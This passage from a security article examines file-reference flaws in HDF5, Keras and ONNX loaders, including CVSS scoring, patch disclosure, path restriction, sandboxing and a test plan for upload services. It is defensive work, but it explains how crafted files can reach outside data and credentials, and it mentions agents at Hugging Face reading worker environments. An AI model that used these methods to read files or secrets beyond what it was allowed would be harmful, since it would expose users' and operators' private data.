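| NVD | 3.1 | No | None | 7.5, high |
| Google | 4.0 | Yes, passively | Low | 7.1, high |
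| GitHub | 3.1 | Yes | Low | 7.1, high |
| Red Hat | 3.1 | Yes | None | 6.5, medium |

For a flaw like this one, CVSS 3.1 adds a score for ease of attack to a score for harm. NVD and Red Hat both give 3.6 for harm, because the flaw can expose any file the process can read but doesn't change or disable anything. NVD assumes that no user has to act, so it gives 3.9 for ease of attack, for a total of 7.5. Red Hat assumes that a user has to load the model, which lowers the ease-of-attack score to 2.8. Before rounding, the sum is slightly over 6.4, and the formula rounds up to one decimal place, so Red Hat's score is 6.5.

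GitHub agrees with Red Hat about the user but assumes a small effect on integrity, meaning that the attack changes some data. This raises the harm score to 4.2 and the total to 7.1. Google's total is also 7.1, but the match is a coincidence because Google used version 4.0, which calculates scores differently.

Red Hat's answers are defensible for a laptop user, and NVD's for a service that opens every upload. Either answer on integrity can be defended, because the attack doesn't change the victim's files but does put numbers into the model that don't belong there.

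Many companies set update deadlines by severity band, so whether they install the same fix within days or months can depend on which database they use. Red Hat also assigns a severity label separately from the numerical score, and it labels this flaw "Important", the second-highest of its four levels, despite the medium score.

Two ONNX flaws that both expose a file through a link have scores even further apart, 8.7 and 4.7. Different assumptions can easily produce such a gap. A flaw that exposes confidential data over a network with no user action scores 8.7 under CVSS 4.0. A flaw that exposes the same data but requires local access, difficult conditions and a user's help scores 4.7 under CVSS 3.1. The second description is closer to how both ONNX attacks work, since each needs a link on the victim's disk and someone to load the model. A hard link is more difficult to deliver than a symbolic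 link, but that alone hardly justifies a four-point difference.

This gap doesn't matter for most ONNX users, because updating to the latest version fixes both flaws. It matters more to Linux distributions, which often copy individual fixes into older versions and have to choose which to copy first.

Other measures are meant to predict attacks rather than harm. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency assessed CVE-2026-1669 the day after publication and recorded no known attacks. On October 19, 2026, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System gave the flaw a 0.33% chance of being exploited within 30 days. About three quarters of all scored flaws had a higher estimate.

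By then attackers had already used external raw storage against Hugging Face. But that attack didn't involve Keras, so it doesn't count as exploitation of the Keras flaw, and the HDF5 feature has no record of its own where anyone could list it. A company that sets its priorities by these numbers would not have learned from them that its own preview service was at risk. Heber and Pourmal avoid this problem by setting deadlines according to what a service does with untrusted files.

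### How a fix can reveal the next flaw

Keras is open source, so publishing a fix also publishes the new checks. Anyone who knows HDF5 can read them and look for a feature they don't cover. The finder of CVE-2026-12480 seems to have done this. NVD's description names the checking method and the exact property it failed to examine. OSV's description of the third flaw likewise names the safe helper functions and the parts of Keras that didn't use them.

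In both cases the finder reported the gap, but an attacker could have found it by reading the same code. The maintainers can't prevent this by hiding the change, because users need the new version and anyone can compare it with the old one.

Maintainers can control how clearly they label a security fix, and an unclear label probably helps attackers more than users. The notes for Keras 3.14.1, which NewReleases reproduces, came out in early May 2026 and listed the ban on virtual datasets under "Saving & Reloading". The CVE record followed about eight weeks later. In the meantime, an attacker could have found the vulnerability by comparing the versions, while ordinary users had little reason to upgrade quickly.

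Publishing the record on the same day as the fix would eliminate most of that interval. Google had reserved the identifier CVE-2026-1669 a day before Keras released the fix, so the release notes could have included it. The maintainers could also delay a release briefly to look for other routes to the same result. This leaves users exposed for longer if someone is already using the reported route, so a deadline such as The HDF Group's seven days makes sense for flaws under attack. For other flaws, a few extra days of searching would be a short delay compared with the three months between Keras's first fix and its second.

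## How can untrusted datasets and models be opened safely?

A service can stop an untrusted file from exposing secrets at several points: when it chooses which formats to accept, when it inspects the file, when the reading software tries to open another file, and when the results leave the process. Checks at any one point miss something, so services need checks at several. Heber and Pourmal say that upload services and viewers of unknown files should at least use a sandbox, refuse external references and plugins, and limit metadata and output.

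### Formats that need fewer checks

The simplest defence is to accept only formats that can't refer to other files. For model weights, the usual choice is safetensors, which Hugging Face created to replace pickle. A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of its header, followed by the header as JSON text and then the weights. For each table of weights, the header lists a name, a number type, the dimensions, and the start and end positions of its data.

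A 256-by-128 table of four-byte numbers might start at position 0 and end at 131,072. Both positions count from the start of the weights in the same file, and the header has no field for another file's name. The format also has no place for code or Python objects. The standard reader checks that the dimensions match the number of bytes and that the tables fill the rest of the file without gaps, so a small file can't declare an enormous array, as one can in HDF5.

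Because safetensors holds only weights, users still need a description of the model's layers and code to run them. Some repositories supply their own Python code for this, which the `transformers` library runs if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. That code can be unsafe even when the weights are stored in safetensors.

A large model's shard index, usually called `model.safetensors.index.json`, still lists other files in its `weight_map` field, and the loader has to check their names. A strict loader could accept only plain file names such as `model-00001-of-00002.safetensors` and reject anything containing a slash or backslash, but it would then fail to load models whose weights are in subdirectories.

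Parquet, the usual recommendation for tables, does have a field for outside files. The optional field `file_path` names the file that holds a column's data. It mainly serves datasets made of many Parquet files, where one `_metadata` file describes all the others. Common readers treated the field differently in their 2025 releases:

| Reader | Treatment of `file_path` |
|---|---|
| PyArrow, reading a single file | Ignores it and reads from the same file |
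| PyArrow, opening a `_metadata` file with `parquet_dataset` | Uses it to find the data files |
| fastparquet | Uses it to find the data files |
| DuckDB | Stops with an error |

This field therefore poses no risk to a service that previews single files with PyArrow or DuckDB. The other two readers parse the named file as Parquet, so a text file would cause an error, but another user's private Parquet table might load.

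Some datasets are useful only because they refer to outside data. Icechunk, a storage system for Zarr arrays, lets a dataset refer to byte ranges in existing files, much as an fsspec index does. The dataset's configuration lists the permitted locations as address prefixes, such as `s3://climate-archive/`. Because the publisher writes that list, the person opening the dataset must also authorize each prefix, through the `authorize_virtual_chunk_access` setting, before Icechunk will load data from it.

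This protects users who know what the prefix covers, but users who copy the authorization line from the publisher's instructions let the publisher choose the prefix. The operator of a service can do better by writing one short list of public archives and using it for every upload. Datasets that refer to any other location would then need manual review.

A converter has to open the original file, so the remaining defences are still needed even if every upload is converted to a safer format. The converter may even copy secret data into a file that looks clean. HDF5's own conversion tool, `h5repack`, has a merge option that can gather datasets reached through external links into one new file, according to Heber and Pourmal.

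### Inspecting an HDF5 file

A service that accepts HDF5 can list a file's references without following them, using the h5py properties described earlier. The function below goes through every group and stops at the first external link, external raw storage or virtual dataset:

```python
import h5py

def refuse_outside_data(f):
    groups, seen = [f], set()
    while groups:
        group = groups.pop()
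        for name in group:
            where = group.name.rstrip("/") + "/" + name
            if "/" in name:
                raise ValueError(where + ": invalid name")
            link = group.get(name, getlink=True)
            if isinstance(link, h5py.ExternalLink):
                raise ValueError(where + ": external link")
            if isinstance(link, h5py.SoftLink):
                continue
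            item = group[name]
            address = h5py.h5o.get_info(item.id).addr
            if address in seen:
                continue
            seen.add(address)
            if isinstance(item, h5py.Group):
                groups.append(item)
            elif isinstance(item, h5py.Dataset):
                if item.external:
                    raise ValueError(where + ": external raw storage")
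                if item.is_virtual:
                    raise ValueError(where + ": virtual dataset")

with h5py.File("upload.h5", "r") as f:
    refuse_outside_data(f)
    rows = f["images"][:5]
```

Suppose `upload.h5` contains a dataset called `images` and a group called `results`. The `results` group contains another group, `january`, whose dataset `labels` stores its bytes in an external text file. The function accepts `images`, opens `results` and then `january`, and stops at `labels` with the message `/results/january/labels: external raw storage`. It never opens the text file, so it gives the same result even if the file doesn't exist.

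The function checks each link before opening it, because `group[name]` would follow an external link. It rejects names that contain a slash because h5py would treat them as paths through several groups. It also records the address of each object, since an HDF5 group can contain itself and the loop would otherwise never end.

The function can safely skip soft links, although Keras rejects them. A soft link leads out of the file only if its path passes through an external link in the same file, and the function rejects any file that contains an external link. Keras's helpers follow one path at a time and don't search the whole file, so rejecting soft links makes more sense there.

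The last lines read the data from the same open file that the function checked. If the program closed the file and reopened it by name, someone could replace it in between. Heber and Pourmal treat any earlier check as advisory unless the program ties the result to the same open file or to a copy that can't change. A service should therefore first copy the upload to somewhere the uploader can't write.

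Refusing all three features would reject some of the synchrotron and climate data that HDF5 added them to support. The service could ask users with such data to copy the outside data into the file before uploading it. It could also allow virtual datasets whose sources are all in the same file.

ONNX files allow a similar inspection. In Python, `onnx.load` with `load_external_data=False` reads the model without opening its weights files, and the program can then examine every `location`. It has to search the whole model, because tensors can also be stored in the settings of individual operations.

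### Why inspection doesn't stop parser errors

The HDF5 library has already parsed part of the untrusted file by the time `refuse_outside_data` starts. HDF5 2.2.0 fixed an error that let a malicious list of shared header entries make the library write past the end of a block of memory, according to The HDF Group's *Release of HDF5 2.2.0 (Newsletter #210)*. It also fixed crashes caused by malformed descriptions of variable-length data. An inspection program has to read such descriptions, so it can trigger these errors.

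Other errors occur only when a program reads values. *CVE-2026-19027*, Lutra Security's copy of The HDF Group's record, describes a memory over-read in the code that unpacks data compressed with the built-in N-Bit filter. A program that reads only headers wouldn't trigger it, but the listing tool `h5ls` can, because it can also print values. A file needs no external reference to trigger the over-read, so it would pass the inspection above and might still expose neighbouring memory when the program reads the first five rows.

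Updating HDF5 is the direct remedy. Version 2.3.0 fixes 14 reported vulnerabilities, and The HDF Group's *HDF5 2.3.0 adds concurrent filtering for chunked reads* advises people who open files from outside sources to prioritize the update. It is unclear whether the N-Bit error is among the 14, because one version of its record lists releases before 2.3.0 as affected, while another lists releases "through 2.3.0".

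A program that inspects files should also limit the memory and plugins they can use. It can add up the declared sizes of the datasets and, if the total is too large, reject the file before allocating any memory. It can turn off filter plugins with the function described earlier, or the person who starts the service can set the environment variable `HDF5_PLUGIN_PRELOAD` to `::`. If a service needs plugins, HDF5 2.2.0 and later can require a trusted signature on each one. Heber and Pourmal warn that upgrading doesn't turn this on, because someone has to build the library with the option and set up the trusted keys.

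### What scanners look for

Many teams scan downloaded models, but a clean result can give them too much confidence. Most scanners look for code. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, checks the model description in a Keras HDF5 file for lambda layers. Its 2025 releases did not check where each dataset's bytes came from, so a weights file with external raw storage would pass. Promptfoo's ModelAudit covers more, including whether an ONNX model's external data lies outside the model's directory.

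There appears to be no published comparison of how well scanners find external references. The closest is the test record for H5Policy, a prototype from The HDF Group that checks an HDF5 file's structure against chosen rules. It has its own parser, so it doesn't share the C library's memory errors. The HDF Group's *H5Policy × SSP SIG integration* lists six test records measured against HDF5 2.2.0. One concerns external links that a program should not follow, and another how to classify a virtual dataset's source paths. None of the six covers external raw storage, the feature used at Hugging Face.

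For each test, The HDF Group records whether the library enforced the rule, diverged from it or crashed, or whether the rule didn't apply. Its summary doesn't give the results of the two tests about references. The tests measure how the HDF5 library behaves on selected files, so they can't show how many dangerous files H5Policy would catch in practice.

A separate parser may interpret a file differently from the library that later reads it. ONNX had this problem when its checker and loader applied different rules to the same path. Heber and Pourmal report many cases in which the H5Policy project's checks reject a malformed file but the HDF5 library doesn't. Two of these involve lists of external files. In one, which nobody has yet investigated, the library reportedly opens the external file before validating the segment that names it.

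### Opening a path beneath a fixed directory

Some formats need to load other files, such as ONNX for large models. The program must ensure that every path leads to a file in the permitted directory. If it checks a path and opens it later, an attacker could change where the path leads in between, so the operating system should check and open it in a single operation.

Linux has offered this since version 5.6 through a system call named `openat2`. The program opens the permitted directory first, then passes that open directory to `openat2` together with the stranger's path. The kernel, the core of the operating system, follows the path one component at a time and refuses to continue if a component breaks a restriction. The manual page *openat2(2)* describes four restrictions that matter here:

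| Restriction | What it refuses | Legitimate use it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Absolute paths, and any `..` or symbolic link that leads out of the directory | Absolute symbolic links, even to files inside the directory |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | Symbolic links anywhere in the path | Caches that use links to avoid storing files twice |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | Special links that Linux provides to the open files and other resources of running programs | Little that a dataset needs |
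| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Paths that cross into another mounted file system | Data directories that an administrator has mounted from elsewhere |

In the earlier example of a model in `/models/cats/`, `RESOLVE_BENEATH` lets `parts/weights.bin` open normally if `parts` is an ordinary directory or a relative link to another directory under `/models/cats/`. The call fails if `parts` is a link that leads outside `/models/cats/`. It also fails for `parts/../../notes.txt`, for `/home/ana/notes.txt`, and for `weights.bin` if it is a symbolic link to Ana's notes.

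An attacker gains nothing by swapping a directory for a link at the right moment, because the program resolves the path only once. If something moves while the kernel is following a `..`, the call may fail with an error, and the program can try again. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks magic links too, but the manual recommends setting `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` explicitly because this may change.

In Hugging Face's download cache, a data file is normally a relative link from `snapshots` to `blobs`. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects this link if the program permits access only to the snapshot's directory. Permitting access to the model's whole cache directory, which contains both folders, lets the model load while still protecting the rest of the disk.

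None of these restrictions stops hard links, because the path to a hard link in `/models/cats/` never leaves the directory. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` doesn't help, because a hard link and its target are always on the same file system. The program can check the link count of the file it has just opened and refuse the file if the count is above one. This also rejects some harmless files, since some backup and package tools use hard links to save space.

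A service can often avoid the problem by copying each upload to a separate file system that holds no secrets, because a hard link can't point to a file on another file system. Many Linux systems also stop users from making hard links to files they don't own and can't write to.

`openat2` exists only on Linux, although FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent, and the standard C library has no function for calling it. A larger problem is that the program must open the file itself to use it. HDF5's C library opens external raw storage internally, using the path in the header, and the program can't open it another way. A Rust reader whose source code is on docs.rs lets the program supply its own component for finding external raw data files. That component could use `openat2` or refuse every request. This is close to what Hardy wanted, because the program provides the file and the library no longer needs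 to open a path with the program's full permissions.

A Linux program that uses the HDF5 C library can permanently limit itself to certain directories with Landlock, a kernel feature available since version 5.13. The limit also applies to files that the program's libraries open. A process limited to the upload's directory can still let HDF5 follow references between the uploaded files. Landlock doesn't block access to outside files through hard links in that directory.

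### The planned HDF5 profile for untrusted files

Programs that use HDF5 would need fewer of these measures if the library had its own controls on opening other files. The h5py maintainers requested a single set of such controls in GitHub issue 6618. The library would apply them before opening the other file, which would close the gap between inspection and reading.

Heber and Pourmal propose four profiles that a program could choose from when it opens a file:

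- `legacy` and `trusted-fast`, which would accept ambiguous older structures
- `forensic`, for examining suspicious files, which would accept such structures with a warning
- `untrusted-strict`, which would reject them

Each profile would also set rules for external files and plugins, and limit memory use and how far compressed data may expand. The library would not silently repair a damaged file while opening it under any profile.

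None of this was available in the library when the audit appeared, and Heber and Pourmal did not count the proposals in the issue as implemented controls. The HDF Group's *Release Specific Information for HDF5 2.x* lists only two new functions for version 2.2.0, both about caching data from cloud storage. The announcement of version 2.3.0 mentions faster reading, wider support for older Linux systems and the security fixes, but no control over external files.

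H5Policy already does part of the work and has four working profiles. The HDF Group can't simply copy its code into the library, because H5Policy uses the GPLv3 licence, which has stricter conditions than the library's BSD licence. Developers would have to rewrite the controls and connect them to every place where the library opens a file. The HDF Group is also still asking which behaviours the profile should permit, reject, or allow only with explicit authorization. Services that accept HDF5 files today can't plan on a release date.

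### Isolating the reader

Isolation limits the damage when the earlier checks miss a file reference or a parser error. The service runs the reader in a separate process that can access only the upload and the software it needs. If the reader follows a reference to a local file, it can find only public software and the uploader's own data.

Linux lists a program's environment variables in a file, which the agents read at Hugging Face. The file shows the variables as they were when the program started, so if a Python program deletes a password from `os.environ` before opening an upload, the password normally stays in the file. A worker that Python creates by copying the parent process inherits it too. The service therefore has to start the reader as a new program whose environment never contained the password.

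The reader process also needs its own user account or its own view of the running processes. Otherwise it may be able to read the environment of its parent process, which probably contains credentials. By default, Kubernetes also provides a file with a token for the cluster's control system, and operators should turn this off for readers.

Removing network access stops a hijacked reader from sending data out or contacting internal machines, as the agents did from Hugging Face's workers. It doesn't stop the HDF5 file read, because the service itself returns those bytes in the preview. A reader without network access can't stream datasets, so another process has to download the dataset first and pass it the file.

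Developers can build the isolation in three main ways:

| Method | What it separates | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The reader's view of files, processes and network | Secrets placed inside it, and flaws in the shared kernel | Low, and most services already use containers |
| System-call filter | The requests a process may make to the kernel | Misuse of the requests it permits | Low at run time, but updates to libraries can break it |
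| Small virtual machine | The whole operating system, including the kernel | Secrets placed inside it, and flaws in the software that runs the virtual machine | More memory, slower starts and extra copying |

A container doesn't protect secrets inside it, such as the credentials in the environment of Hugging Face's workers. A container for untrusted files should run under an ordinary account, with read-only software and no special privileges.

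A system-call filter can permit or forbid a kind of request, such as opening a file, but it can't check the path, so it can't permit one file and forbid another. Such a filter can still be enough for a self-contained HDF5 file. The program reading it loads its libraries and opens the file, then turns on a filter that forbids opening anything else. HDF5 can keep reading the open file, but an external reference causes an error. The filter will also break any library that tries to load another part of itself later.

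The HDF5-UDF extension lets a dataset contain a small program that calculates its values, and it filters the program's system calls based on trust. According to HDF5-UDF's *Security considerations*, each trust profile has a file listing the system calls that its members' programs may make. A preview service could similarly allow more system calls for files from partner laboratories than for files from anonymous uploaders.

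A small virtual machine gives the strongest separation of the three, because an attacker who takes over its kernel still has to escape the virtual machine. Amazon's Firecracker, which many cloud services use, can start one in about an eighth of a second. A public service that opens files from anyone has good reason to use a virtual machine, while a researcher who opens a few downloads a week can use a container without network access.

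Whichever method a service chooses, it should open each upload in a new environment. Otherwise an uploaded file might refer to data left over from another user's file, or a memory error might expose that user's rows.

The last thing to secure is the reader's output. Python's `multiprocessing` module normally passes results between processes as pickles, so a hijacked reader could run code in the parent process that receives them. The reader should instead return plain text or numbers, and the parent should check their type, dimensions and total size. These checks limit how much a single preview can disclose, but they can't detect every secret, since the bytes of a password can be returned as ordinary numbers.

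### Tests for a service

A team can test these defences with harmless files on a copy of its own service. Each test needs a text file outside the upload directory that contains a recognizable word, such as "cat". The team should first run each test file with the protections turned off, to confirm that its reference to the text file works. A virtual dataset with a misspelled path shows only fill values, so the service would appear to pass the test even if it were unprotected.

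The team should also trace which files the reader opens, as the finder of the first Keras flaw did, because an error message may appear only after the reader has opened the outside file.

| Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| An HDF5 dataset, two groups down, with external raw storage in the text file | The service refuses it and never opens the text file |
| An external link and a virtual dataset that lead to a harmless HDF5 file | The same for both |
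| The first file again, renamed to `.nc` and placed inside a `.keras` archive | The same |
| An ONNX model whose data file is `../notes.txt`, then a symbolic link, then a hard link | The service refuses all three |
| An index with a local path where the loader expects a web address | The service refuses the path |
| An fsspec index with a generator that only adds two numbers | The service doesn't evaluate it |
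| A small file that declares a 40 GB array | The service refuses it before allocating the memory |
| A harmless file that someone replaces after inspection | The reader uses the inspected copy |
| A script inside the reader that lists its environment, its readable files and its parent's environment | It finds no credentials |
| A script inside the reader that contacts a test server on the internal network | The connection fails |
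| Two uploads in a row, where the first leaves a marked file behind | The second can't find the marked file |
| Reader output of the wrong type or size | The parent process discards it |
| One ordinary file of each supported kind | It loads correctly |

The scripts in the table simulate a reader that an attacker has already taken over, so they test the isolation even if every file check works. The team should repeat the tests after each update to a reader or loading library, because an update can add a format. The team should also confirm that the service logs each refusal with its reason and path, so that someone can notice a stranger trying one reference after another.
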